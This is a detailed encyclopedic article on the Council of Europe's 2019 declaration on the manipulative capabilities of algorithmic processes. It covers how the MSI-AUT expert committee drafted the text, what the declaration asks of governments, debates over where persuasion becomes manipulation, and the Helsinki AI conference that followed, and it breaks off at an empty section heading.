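# The Council of Europe's 2019 declaration on manipulation by algorithms and the expert committee behind it (MSI-AUT)

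## How the declaration was drafted, from March 2018 to February 2019

The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) is a three-page political statement about how algorithms can influence people's opinions and decisions. It creates no legal duties. The Committee of Ministers, the body through which European governments run the Council of Europe, warned that machine learning tools are increasingly able to predict choices and to influence emotions and thoughts, and that this puts fair elections at risk. Much of its concern was with micro-targeting, which means using profiles built from people's data to send different messages to small groups or individuals. An expert committee, MSI-AUT, prepared the text in 2018, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 13 February 2019, eleven months after the experts first discussed the idea.

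### The institutions and the texts they adopt

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and much larger, with 47 member states in 2019, including Russia and Turkey. The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds all of them, and the European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints that a state has broken it. Two of the Convention's articles come up repeatedly in the drafting of the declaration: Article 9, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions.

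Under the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), each state has one representative and one vote on the Committee of Ministers. The representative is the foreign minister, who may send an alternate. In practice the alternates, diplomats known as the Ministers' Deputies, do most of the work, and they adopted the 2019 declaration. The declaration is unrelated to the Committee's role in supervising whether states carry out the binding judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a role described in the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*.

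The Council of Europe's *Committee of Ministers' documents*, a guide to what the ministers adopt, lists declarations, recommendations and treaties as separate types of text. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation is not binding but has a basis in the Council's Statute. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)12* (2010) on judges opens by citing Article 15.b of the Statute, which lets the ministers recommend action to governments and ask what they have done about it. The 2019 declaration does not open this way or ask governments to report back.

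The advantage of a declaration is speed. The clearest evidence is from April 2018, when officials worried that a planned recommendation on quality journalism would arrive too late proposed that the organisation react rapidly, "perhaps in the form of a declaration", according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 13th meeting* (2018). The ministers had also issued a declaration on digital technology before. The Council of Europe's *Declaration of the Committee of Ministers on Risks to Fundamental Rights* (2013) dealt with digital tracking and surveillance, and it started from interference with private life. Six years later the ministers would argue that a focus on privacy was too narrow.

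A text of this kind normally starts with an expert committee and then goes to a steering committee of government representatives, in this case the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI). The CDMSI's small Bureau comments on drafts, and its plenary amends and approves them. Before adoption, the text usually also goes to a rapporteur group, which the Council of Europe describes as an informal working structure of the Ministers' Deputies that prepares decisions for adoption. For example, the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 16th meeting of Steering Committee* (2019) lists a CDMSI report on the agenda of one rapporteur group, the GR-H, for 12 September 2019 and on the Deputies' agenda six days later.

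### MSI-AUT and its assignment

MSI-AUT was the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on human rights dimensions of automated data processing*, and its subject included AI. Its terms of reference ran from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019 and provided for 13 members. The CDMSI designated seven of them as representatives of governments or member states. The Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts, who were to have recognised expertise in freedom of expression and the independence of the media. The committee had four two-day meetings, a meeting budget of €34,100 a year, and half a secretariat post in each of two staff grades.

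The committee had three tasks: to follow up an earlier study on algorithms "with a view to the preparation of a possible standard setting instrument", to study how new digital technologies, including AI, affect human rights, and to study liability and jurisdiction in defamation law. The first task did not specify the kind of instrument, which left room for a declaration, but nobody had asked for one. The Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2018) for the opening meeting, dated 21 February, gives the expected result as a recommendation.

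The earlier study, by another expert committee, MSI-NET, covered the human rights dimensions of automated data processing, particularly algorithms, and possible regulation. The CDMSI approved that study in December 2017, together with one on the use of the internet in electoral campaigns, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2018) on the CDMSI's June plenary. The declaration would combine these two subjects. At its first meeting, MSI-AUT reviewed the algorithm study's conclusions, focusing on the imbalance of power between private and public actors in designing, owning and running algorithms, and on whether people who are harmed have an effective remedy.

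At that meeting the members unanimously elected Luukas Ilves of Estonia, deputy director of the Lisbon Council, as chair. The vice-chair was Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor at Hamburg who directed the Hans-Bredow Institute for Media Research. Several other members worked on subjects close to those in the final declaration. Luciano Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, and Natali Helberger was professor of information law at Amsterdam. Karen Yeung worked across law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, and Seda Gürses worked on computer security at Leuven. Joe McNamee ran European Digital Rights, a campaigning organisation, and Gabrielle Guillemin was a lawyer at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Judging by the posts in the attendance list, the committee had no psychologist and no specialist in how voters decide, although the declaration would make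 claims about psychology and voters' decisions.

Companies could attend without a vote. Google and Deutsche Telekom sent people to the first meeting, Google and Microsoft to the second.

It is harder to say who wrote the declaration, because the meeting reports name no rapporteur for it. MSI-AUT appointed Pierluigi Perri, a professor of computer law in Milan, as rapporteur for the recommendation and Yeung as rapporteur for the study on AI, and it gave the defamation study to an outside consultant. The only direct statement about who would draft the declaration is in the CDMSI Bureau's report of April 2018: "A first draft will be prepared by the Secretariat." So the organisation's permanent staff was to write the first version, with the experts cutting and redirecting it afterwards.

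### From a proposal to four messages

The idea of a declaration first appears in the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018), the French minutes of the committee's meeting of 6 and 7 March 2018. Under its first task, the committee considered a proposal for two texts. One was the recommendation it already expected to write, and the other was a document, "éventuellement une déclaration" (possibly a declaration), on the power of algorithmic processes to manipulate the formation of opinions, media environments and democratic processes. This second text would be based on Article 9 as well as Article 10 and would address cognitive sovereignty, the minutes' term for, roughly, a person's control over their own thinking.

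Ten days after the meeting ended, on 17 March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The order of events suggests that the idea for the declaration did not come from this scandal. The subject was also not new. The *Guardian* had reported in December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological profiles from the same firm, based on Facebook data, and in May 2017 the British data protection regulator had opened an investigation into data analytics in political campaigns.

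The minutes of the March meeting, however, are dated 27 March, so the earliest written record of the proposal is later than the newspaper reports, and whoever wrote the minutes could have had those reports in mind. The timetable annexed to the minutes has no slot for the declaration in 2018, which suggests that it was still a loose idea. By 12 April the plan was definite enough for the Secretariat to be starting on a draft. Most likely, the proposal came before the scandal and the scandal made it more urgent, but the added urgency is a guess, because the passages on the declaration in the 2018 minutes never mention the company.

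At the April meeting of the CDMSI Bureau, with seven people present, members also stressed that Article 10 contains "the freedom to form your opinion" and that technology can manipulate this freedom. But the article refers to the freedom to hold opinions. The difference matters for a text about manipulation, because someone whose views have been shaped covertly is still free to hold them. The ministers eventually asserted a right to form opinions, without citing Article 9 or Article 10 for it.

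In June the full CDMSI backed the plan. Delegates wanted a declaration that would draw the attention of policy makers and the public to the "manipulative powers of algorithm-empowered tracking devices", which could be used to predict and also to "manipulate and control economic, social and political behaviour". The reference to tracking devices was later dropped, but paragraph 8 of the adopted text keeps the pairing of manipulation and control almost word for word. *CDMSI assesses progress and discusses its roadmap*, the Council of Europe's news item on the June plenary, lists the declaration as one of MSI-AUT's three planned deliverables.

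The experts took up the first draft at their second meeting, on 17 and 18 September 2018 (the cover of the minutes has the 18th and 19th). Floridi, Guillemin and Perri were absent. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018), the committee agreed to narrow the draft to four messages:

- Data raise problems that go beyond privacy and the protection of personal data, and these need exploring.
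- The aggregation of data changes whole environments, directly and indirectly, and so shapes conditions even for individuals and societies that gain nothing from the technology.
- The possible manipulative effects of algorithmic processing need further exploration and analysis.
- States need to reassess whether their rules for fair and honest elections still work in the digital age.

The third message cautiously treats manipulation as a possible effect that should be studied. Two months later, the experts' draft had the ministers draw attention to a "growing threat" to people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. The draft still called the effects "underexplored", but the emphasis had shifted from the need for research to warning of a threat. The November draft also did not fully keep to the narrower scope, since it contains passages on digital literacy, the responsibilities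 of industry, independent media and diversity in research as well as all four messages.

On 2 October, the Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2018) for the next Bureau meeting still had the "manipulative powers" of algorithmic processes in the declaration's title. The September minutes, issued on 17 October, had "manipulative capabilities" instead, and the final title kept that wording. The Bureau met on 15 and 16 October with five people present. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2018) records that the Bureau agreed with the substance of the draft and that delegates asked for a style that policy makers and the public would find easier to understand. The experts' next draft still referred to "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion", and the ministers adopted that phrase unchanged.

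### Three versions compared

Three dated versions of the declaration can be compared. The first is the experts' draft of 16 November, the Council of Europe's *Draft Declaration of the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2018). The second is the text that the CDMSI approved at its plenary of 27 to 30 November, appended to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2018). The third is the adopted declaration. Most sentences are the same in all three, and the table lists the differences that affect meaning.

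| Passage | Experts, 16 November 2018 | CDMSI, 27–30 November 2018 | Adopted, 13 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machine learning tools can influence | "an anticipated course of action" | adds "emotions and thoughts" | as in November |
| Algorithmic tools and commercial purposes | "may be used" | "are widely used" | as in November |
| Legal guarantees | "appropriate measures" against "interference" | "appropriate and proportionate measures" against "illegitimate interference" | as in November |
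| Experiments on users | "computational" | "behavioural" | as in November |
| Kinds of segregation that sorting people reinforces | social, cultural, legal, economic | adds religious | as in November |
| Data used to sort and target people | "massive amounts of" data | no change | "massive amounts of" removed |
| What needs democratic oversight | "development, deployment and use" | no change | adds "design" |
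| Economic abuse | "abuse of monopolies" | no change | "abuse of position of market power" |
| Uses of "must" | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The CDMSI had the draft on its agenda for the morning of 28 November. The Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2018) for the plenary refers to comments by the Bureau and written comments from members, and the government delegates made further amendments during the discussion. Their minutes record "wide support". Such support was not guaranteed, since at the same plenary the CDMSI had to prepare its declaration on journalism in two versions, with and without footnotes, in case Russia entered a reservation. The minutes mention no such difficulty over the declaration on algorithms.

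The delegates' amendments strengthened the declaration's account of the problem but weakened its proposed response. Influence on "emotions and thoughts" is a bigger claim than influence on a course of action, and it brings the text back towards Article 9 and freedom of thought, where the experts had started in March. The small change from "may be used" to "are widely used" is probably the boldest edit, because the verb applies to a whole list of uses. The list begins with commercial purposes, then adds political reasons ("increasingly") and "ambitions of anti- or undemocratic power gain, warfare, or to inflict direct harm". Read literally, the amended sentence says that all of this was already happening, not just that it could, and the declaration cites no evidence for that.

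The word "proportionate" adds less to the remedy than it seems to. A law against manipulative persuasion restricts speech, and the Convention already allows such restrictions only if they are necessary in a democratic society, a test that involves proportion. "Illegitimate" changes the remedy more. The experts had asked for legal guarantees against influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or biases, or encroaches on independent decisions. Adding "illegitimate" lets a government reply that some influence of this kind, for example in ordinary advertising, is legitimate and needs no new law. The text does not show whether the delegates intended this or only wanted to echo the phrase "unacceptable manipulation" in the preceding item.

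### Adoption "without change"

The CDMSI approved the draft "for urgent transmission to the Committee of Ministers", according to *The Commissioner for Human Rights Dunja Mijatovic at the Steering Committee*, a Council of Europe news item on the plenary. About eleven weeks later, at their 1337th meeting, the Deputies adopted it alongside the declaration on journalism (Council of Europe, *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 13 February 2019*, 2019). MSI-AUT's recommendation, which it had expected to write from the start, was then still in draft.

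When MSI-AUT met again on 18 and 19 March 2019, Patrick Penninckx, the head of the Information Society Department, thanked the members for their work on the declaration. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019), the Committee of Ministers had adopted it "swiftly and without change". The adoption was swift, but the text had changed since the CDMSI approved it. The last column of the table shows edits made after November. "Without change" may still be accurate if the Deputies adopted a draft that the Secretariat or a rapporteur group had already revised. Neither MSI-AUT's minutes nor the CDMSI's record who made the changes.

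None of these late edits adds or removes a request to governments, but two of them widen the text slightly. Oversight now begins when an algorithm is designed. "Market power" covers large companies that are not monopolies, which in practice means most of the big platforms, since each can name a competitor. Without "massive amounts of", the stated threat no longer depends on the quantity of data, but this edit may have been only tidying, since paragraphs 2 and 4 still stress quantity.

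The most visible change, and the easiest to overrate, was the replacement of "must" with "should" in five passages: on data protection debates, the power of those who use algorithmic tools, micro-targeting, diversity in research, and what voters are entitled to during a campaign. In a treaty, this edit would have turned duties into advice. Because a declaration imposes no duties, the edit only softened the tone and perhaps removed a phrase that campaigners could have quoted to a government before an election. The drafters kept one "must", in paragraph 1, on member states' obligation to ensure the rights in the Convention to everyone within their jurisdiction, online as well as offline. That obligation is binding, but it predates the declaration by decades.

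## What the declaration says and what it asks of governments

The declaration describes a problem in nine numbered paragraphs, then sets out in a list of unnumbered points what the ministers want done about it, including five lettered requests to member states. Paragraphs 1 to 3 are mostly preamble, and the argument starts in paragraph 4. The preamble restates the states' human rights obligations, notes how much of daily life depends on digital services, and credits technology with strengthening people's autonomy.

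### From small conveniences to cognitive autonomy

The Council of Europe's ministers begin by noting that people voluntarily give up data in return for small conveniences, and that few know how much their everyday devices collect. Developers use the data to train systems that rank search results, predict and shape preferences, and change what information reaches people. The data are sometimes also used for behavioural experiments on users.

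Computers can then infer intimate facts from data that look harmless, so someone who has never told anyone about a debt or an illness may still reveal it through purchases and searches. Companies and campaigns can sort people into categories, which the ministers say reinforces segregation and discrimination, and use the resulting profiles to micro-target them.

Paragraph 7 concerns optimisation, in which a developer gives a system a goal and the system keeps adjusting to reach that goal more fully. The paragraph would apply even if nobody sent a targeted message, although the Council of Europe's press notice, *Algorithmic processes risk being used to manipulate social and political behaviours* (2019), singles out micro-targeting. For example, a news feed built to maximise the time people spend on it will favour whatever holds their attention, even where accuracy suffers. If millions of people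 use the feed, newspapers write headlines to suit it and politicians pick topics that do well on it, so it also affects people who have never opened it. The ministers give no such example, but this is presumably what they mean by effects on "users and non-users alike".

In paragraphs 8 and 9, the ministers conclude that machine learning tools can influence emotions and thoughts, and that personalised persuasion may therefore weaken cognitive autonomy, a person's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. They argue that human rights, democracy and the rule of law all rest on a belief in people as equal and "independent moral agents". A vote has authority because the voter chose it, so it loses some of that authority if someone else can steer the choice unnoticed, even if the votes are counted honestly.

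The weakest step in this argument is from inferring something about a person to influencing that person. A campaign may know that someone is anxious and still be unable to change their vote, and the ministers cite no study showing that such knowledge lets campaigns change votes.

### Why data protection law is not enough

Data protection law mainly governs who may collect information about identifiable people, for what purpose and on what grounds. It can stop a company from secretly reusing a customer's data. It does much less to protect the person who never opened the news feed, because the company behind the feed may hold no data about that person. It also does little to restrict campaigners who know only that a district has many night-shift workers and advertise there at three in the morning. For this reason the ministers refer to "personal and non-personal data" and to effects on whole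 societies.

Jones (2020) makes the same distinction in *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances*, an article for the think tank Chatham House. Capturing people's attention need not intrude on their privacy, and manipulating their political thinking need not involve personally targeted messages. The two harms can also occur together. According to Privacy International's *The UN Report on Disinformation*, a UN expert found that opaque, highly personalised advertising intrudes on both privacy and the right to form ideas free from manipulation.

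In paragraph 5, the ministers ask those debating data protection law to consider children, marginalised people who face language barriers, and people whose large digital footprint exposes them to surveillance. They also ask for protection beyond privacy. The day after adoption, a notice on the Council of Europe's data protection pages quoted only this one of the declaration's five requests. *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies* (2022), a paper on online games, cites the declaration in its case for going beyond privacy regulation. However, a legal summary by Chochon (2019), in *Committee of Ministers*, describes the request as one for frameworks "related to personal data", which omits its aim of going further than data protection.

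### The five requests

Request (a) is for senior officials to give the issue priority, because it often falls between the mandates of existing authorities. Suppose a campaign aims a misleading advertisement at people with gambling debts. The data protection authority may check how the campaign got the data, and the electoral commission may check what it spent, but neither has to examine whether the advertisement manipulated anyone. To meet the request, a government would have to give a minister or senior official responsibility for that question and the power to bring the regulators together.

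In request (b), the ministers ask states to consider whether they need protection beyond privacy and personal data. A government that seriously reviewed the gaps in existing law would meet this request, even if it concluded that it needed no new law.

Request (c) is for "open-ended, informed and inclusive" public debates on where persuasion becomes manipulation. A parliamentary inquiry or a citizens' assembly would qualify if it produced guidance. This request is more demanding than it looks. Discussing a similar UN proposal, O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues point out in *The right to freedom of thought* (2023) that most countries rarely hold such consultations even on better-established rights.

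Request (d), the most demanding, asks governments to ensure that effective legal guarantees exist against manipulation. This means checking whether a manipulated person has a usable remedy under advertising, consumer or election law, and legislating if not. But the request covers only "such forms of illegitimate interference", and the debate in (c) is meant to help establish which forms those are, so a government that never starts the debate can also put off legislating.

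Request (e), for digital literacy and public awareness, is the easiest to meet, because governments can use school lessons and information campaigns. But it does not address the problem well, since a person who knows that profiling exists still cannot see their own profile, and awareness does little against subliminal influence.

The declaration's remaining points are less specific. It says states should support research into technologies that increase autonomy, equality and welfare, and create incentives for services that meet the needs of neglected communities. The ministers only acknowledge "the need to consider" companies' growing responsibility to be fair, transparent and accountable. They want academics to study how algorithmic tools affect emotional well-being and political choices as well as consumer behaviour, a point that keeps the experts' early phrase "cognitive sovereignty".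 They also want states to assess whether these tools need stronger democratic oversight, and they stress the role of independent media as watchdogs. Finally, they call for a worldwide dialogue to avoid "path dependencies", early choices about technology that later become hard to reverse.

### Permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation

The ministers describe manipulation as influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the "independence and authenticity" of a person's decisions. They join these criteria with "and/or", so meeting one is enough.

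Two invented cases show how the marks work. One party writes under its own name to everyone on a register of farms, promising to keep a tax rebate on farm diesel. A rival party uses a model to infer who is anxious, based on their late-night phone use and search histories. At one in the morning, when the model predicts that these people will be most worried, the party shows them an advertisement about burglaries.

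People read both messages, so neither is subliminal in the strict sense of being too brief or faint to notice. But the ministers also write of "sub-conscious" persuasion, which suggests that they meant influence that works in ways people do not notice. A farmer can easily guess why the diesel message arrived, whereas the anxious person has no way of knowing that a model was used to choose the recipient and the hour.

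The burglary advertisement also exploits a vulnerability, since the party chose these people and this hour because fear makes them easier to sway. The diesel message does not, because owning a farm is an interest rather than a weakness. But if it read "they will take your rebate away", it would bear one of the marks, because it would draw on loss aversion, the cognitive bias of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

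Independence is the hardest criterion to apply. The farmer can compare the parties' offers before voting, and the anxious person can do the same the next morning. The rival party could also argue that people who worry about burglary deserve to hear its policy on it. To show that the party had encroached on someone's decision, a regulator would need to know how that person would have voted otherwise, which nobody can observe.

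Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, suggests avoiding this difficulty by judging manipulation objectively, without requiring proof that it affected anyone. A regulator could then examine the model and the schedule. This approach suits the burglary advertisement, which is manipulative almost entirely because of its targeting and timing. If the party showed the same advertisement to the whole town at noon, it would be ordinary campaigning. Such a law could avoid restricting the content of political speech, but regulators would need access to campaigns' targeting instructions, and the law would also cover attempts that had no effect.

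Other definitions of manipulation are narrower than the ministers'. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) quotes an influential account by Daniel Susser and colleagues, in which manipulation must be intentional, covert and exploitative, so an open appeal to loss aversion would not count. In *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom*, Keese and Leiser (2025) ask whether the influence or its source was hidden, whether the target was vulnerable or had less information or power, and whether the influence affected a serious kind of thought or a core aspect of autonomy. They also consider how often it occurred and for how long. By that standard, a month of burglary advertisements might interfere with freedom of thought even if a single one might not.

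*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed 2021), a report by the then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, provides the most practical questions: whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the intended influence, whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power, and whether there was harm. Shaheed reports that commentators disagree about harm, which some see as an aggravating factor rather than a requirement. A regulator could answer the questions about consent and awareness largely from documents, but could not assess "authenticity" that way.

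### Political redlining

The ministers want voters to have comparable information from across the political spectrum and to be aware of the dangers of political redlining, which means campaigning only to the people most likely to be influenced. *Digital Technologies and Elections*, a report co-written by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, later quoted this passage.

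The name comes from the practice of circling in red ink the neighbourhoods where banks and insurers would offer worse terms, often because the residents were poor or belonged to racial minorities. Howard applied it to political information in *Political Redlining and Issue Publics*, an extract from a 2006 book on American campaigns. Howard used it more broadly than the ministers did, to include people's own choices, such as getting their news mainly from a trade union's website. The ministers probably took the term from the Council of Europe's earlier study of internet campaigning. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2018), that study included advice to election monitors to watch for redlining.

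In a hypothetical town of 100,000 voters, a campaign uses a model to identify 60,000 people with firm party loyalties, 30,000 who seldom vote, and 10,000 likely voters who are undecided. Contacting one person costs €1. If contact wins over one in 20 of the undecided, €10,000 wins 500 votes, at €20 each. If contact brings out one in 100 of those who seldom vote, €30,000 wins 300 votes, at €100 each. The campaign therefore contacts the 10,000 undecided voters and ignores everyone else. A rival with similar data will choose much the same people, so competition between the parties does not help the other 90,000.

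Campaign managers consider this reasonable, and Howard quotes one user of targeting tools who called contacting nonvoters a "big waste of time". Baiocco (2021) argues in *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy* that a ban on targeting would favour the wealthy and the status quo. In the invented town, for example, a small party with €10,000 and no targeting would reach 10,000 people at random, including about 1,000 undecided voters and 3,000 who seldom vote, and would gain about 80 votes instead of 500. A party with €100,000 could still contact everyone and gain 800.

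The harm to people whom campaigns leave out can build up. Campaigns skip people who did not vote last time because contacting them looks like a poor use of resources, and this gives those people less reason to vote next time. Ross and Spencer (2024), in *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence*, found that when American states began giving campaigns people's voting histories, the campaigns became far less likely to contact the poor. In the 2020 presidential election, 53 per cent of citizens with family incomes below $30,000 reported voting, against 83 per cent of those above $100,000. But the gap has been about 30 points for half a century, so it predates modern micro-targeting, and campaigns' use of data can explain only part of it.

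Raising awareness is a weak remedy here, because people rarely notice when they haven't been sent a message. Giving voters comparable information is better. If the state posted a booklet with every party's programme to all 100,000 voters, it would reach the people campaigns skip without taking a cheap tool away from small parties.

### A right without an article

The ministers cite no article of the Convention as the source of the right to form opinions and take decisions "independently of automated systems", and no article states that right in those words. The closest is Article 9, under which states may restrict only the manifestation of religion or belief. Most scholars therefore regard inner thought as absolutely protected.

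Judges have rarely used the right to freedom of thought in Article 9. Benziger (2024), in *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, found only one decision on what counts as a thought, *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), in which parents lost a case about their choice of a name for their child. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), members of a sect complained that they had been held while others tried to "deprogramme" their beliefs, and the European Court of Human Rights found their detention unlawful without examining Article 9. Shaheed also says that the Court sidesteps the right, but reads another of its judgments as treating an intention to vote for a party as a thought. That would bring Article 9 close to the ministers' concern about elections. Benziger expects that states have a duty to protect freedom of thought, which matters because political parties and companies do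 much of the targeting.

O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that if some speech violates other people's freedom of thought, that right, being absolute, should always prevail over the speaker's freedom of expression, and people may then speak less freely. The ministers asked for "proportionate" measures, which suits rights that courts can balance against each other, such as privacy and expression. This may be one reason they left Article 9 out. By doing so, they presented as settled a right that scholars are still trying to establish. Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues that Article 9, which in practice protects only settled religious and philosophical beliefs, should also protect the process by which people form political judgments.

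### Objections to the wording

The ministers call the threat "growing" and its effects "understudied". They write that the effects "cannot be underestimated" but end by calling the concern "possibly underestimated". Describing the threat as growing is partly defensible, since anyone can see, without measuring the effects on people, that companies hold more data and predict behaviour better than they used to. But a threat to people's decisions also depends on those effects. O'Callaghan and colleagues ask, without claiming to have an answer, whether reactions to AI and big data have features of a moral panic, like the 1950s alarm that gory comic books produced juvenile delinquents.

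Before MSI-AUT began work, Kreiss (2017) had argued in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* that the evidence of harm from micro-targeting was thin and that campaigns mostly use it to mobilise their own supporters. Natali Helberger, who joined MSI-AUT, had co-edited the journal issue in which his essay appeared, so she very likely knew the argument. Kreiss also questioned the ideal of the independent, rational voter. If people vote largely out of loyalty to a group, as much political science suggests, it is unclear what an "independent" decision would look like or how a campaign could encroach on it.

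The criterion about cognitive biases also covers much ordinary advertising. A shop that announces "only three left" exploits the fear of missing out, and few people would call this a human rights issue. Faraoni (2023) argues that algorithmic techniques differ from any human persuasion because they draw on far more information about the target and find connections that no person could see. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but the ministers' wording does not include this difference, so a court applying it literally could not distinguish the shop sign from the burglary advertisement. Adding a requirement of unequal knowledge or power, as Keese and Leiser do, would help.

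The operative language is weak even for a declaration. The ministers encourage, underline, acknowledge, stress, emphasise and draw attention, and they set no deadline.

The best reply to these objections is that the ministers did not claim to have drawn the line. They wrote that manipulation "may take the form" of the three marks, and they asked for public debate to settle the rest. Later work supports their caution. In 2020 Jones called the Council of Europe a pioneer but still saw an urgent need for work on the dividing line. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, still asked when a person's mind deserves absolute protection and when ordinary privacy law is enough. It also recommended inclusive public debate, as the ministers had six years earlier. The reply is weaker for request (d), which calls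 for legal guarantees before anyone has agreed on what they should forbid. The ministers also did not ask governments to report back, so a government that never held the debate did not have to explain why.

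## The Helsinki conference and the laws that followed, 2019 to 2026

Thirteen days after the ministers adopted the declaration, the Council of Europe opened a two-day conference, "Governing the Game Changer", at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki. It organised the event with Finland, which then held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers. The organisers wanted a debate on how to gain the most from AI with the least risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the conference web page, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019). They invited governments, companies, researchers, civil society groups and the media.

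Finland's justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, and the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Liliane Maury Pasquier, opened the second day, which included a session on AI and the rule of law (Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence*). Participants also discussed whether ethical guidelines were enough. According to the closing speech (Council of Europe's *High-level Conference "Governing the Game Changer"*, 2019), David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, and industry representatives said that AI needed binding rules. The speaker recalled that ethical debate about medicine had led to a 1997 treaty and a protocol banning human cloning, "a prime example of a red line". The week before the conference, Access Now had argued in *Europe poised to lead on rights-respecting artificial intelligence?* that there are areas where nobody should deploy AI,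 and that society should not have to prove why.

### How the conference was connected to the declaration

MSI-AUT heard about preparations for the Helsinki conference in September 2018, at the meeting where it cut the draft declaration to four messages. The CDMSI later sent the text to the ministers as urgent, and they adopted it. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, then told its readers that the conference would take up the same issues. The conference took place on 26 and 27 February 2019, although the Observatory's notice dates it to 2020 and some other secondary pages date it to 2018. The timing suggests that officials wanted the declaration ready for Helsinki, but the European Parliament elections of May 2019 would explain the hurry equally well.

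In March 2019 Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe's director for the information society and action against crime, thanked MSI-AUT for its "contribution" to the Helsinki conference. The Council's minutes do not describe this contribution. Members may have spoken there or advised the organisers.

The conference's conclusions, the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), probably borrow wording from the declaration. They begin with a list of what people use digital tools for: "news consumption, education, entertainment, commercial transactions and multiple other facets of daily life". Paragraph 2 of the declaration has the same four items in the same order, followed by "multiple other forms of everyday activities". Both texts also describe technology as creating "optimal conditions for the exercise of human rights". The conference page credits the conclusions to Aeva Aittoniemi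 and Patrick Penninckx, who probably had the declaration in front of them, since Penninckx headed the department that provided MSI-AUT's secretariat. The shared wording comes from the declaration's preamble, which describes the benefits of technology, and the conclusions leave out the declaration's warning.

### The twelve conclusions

The conference's conclusions do not mention manipulation or micro-targeting. The declaration refers repeatedly to machine learning and algorithms but never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The ministers had written about manipulation, whatever technology caused it, while the conference dealt with all the effects of artificial intelligence.

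Both texts still call for independent research into effects on individuals and societies, democratic oversight from the design stage onwards, and better public awareness. The seventh conclusion, that democracy requires "an independently informed public", comes closest to the declaration's main concern. However, the conclusions propose to secure this through open debate, new skills and trust in the information environment, without mentioning anyone who might be trying to undermine it.

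The conclusions deal with decision-making systems more practically than the declaration does. They call for risk assessment before and during use, automated processes that a human reviewer can examine, and effective remedies whenever someone alleges a human rights violation. AI may support trained judges in court, but humans must control the content of the law. These safeguards suit people who are refused a loan or a welfare payment by an algorithm, because they know about the refusal and can ask someone to review it. The safeguards do much less for people who see a manipulative advertisement, because there is no decision to review and they may never suspect manipulation.

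The conclusions are also firmer in tone than the declaration. They use "must" eight times, compared with once in the declaration. This is probably because the conclusions were the organisers' guidance and did not need the approval of 47 governments.

### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In the closing speech, the Council of Europe promised to look for gaps in existing law, to keep writing recommendations for particular sectors, and to explore whether a general legal instrument on AI was feasible. The written conclusions are vaguer on the last point and contain only a request that the organisation "assess the need for further measures". The speaker added that the conclusions would guide the ministers when they met in Helsinki that May.

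At that meeting, 47 governments agreed to start working on legal frameworks for AI, as Kleijssen later told a session reported in Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019). The Committee of Ministers took a more cautious step in September 2019, when it approved terms of reference for an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, summarise the study that CAHAI adopted in December 2020. The study proposed nine principles and priorities and concluded that existing law was inadequate and a new framework was needed.

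MSI-AUT finalised its draft recommendation on 4 November 2019, according to Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019), though government representatives on the CDMSI could still propose changes. The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation on 8 April 2020 as CM/Rec(2020)1. Europe was then in the first wave of COVID-19, and the Council of Europe presented the text largely as advice on using algorithms in the pandemic. Leblanc, in *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations*, reports that it asks governments to take precautions and to refuse systems that risk irreversible damage or are too opaque for human control.

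The recommendation treats manipulation as one problem among many. The declaration had only noted that companies sometimes use people's data for behavioural experiments. In the recommendation, the ministers ask states to prohibit experiments designed to deceive or exploit people. They also ask for informed consent to experiments likely to significantly affect human rights. The recommendation includes freedom of thought among the rights at stake, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts recommendation on human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* notes. The ministers had left that right out of the declaration.

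CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the binding Framework Convention on AI with the EU and eleven non-European states, including the United States and Japan. The ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### The right to form opinions in the Framework Convention

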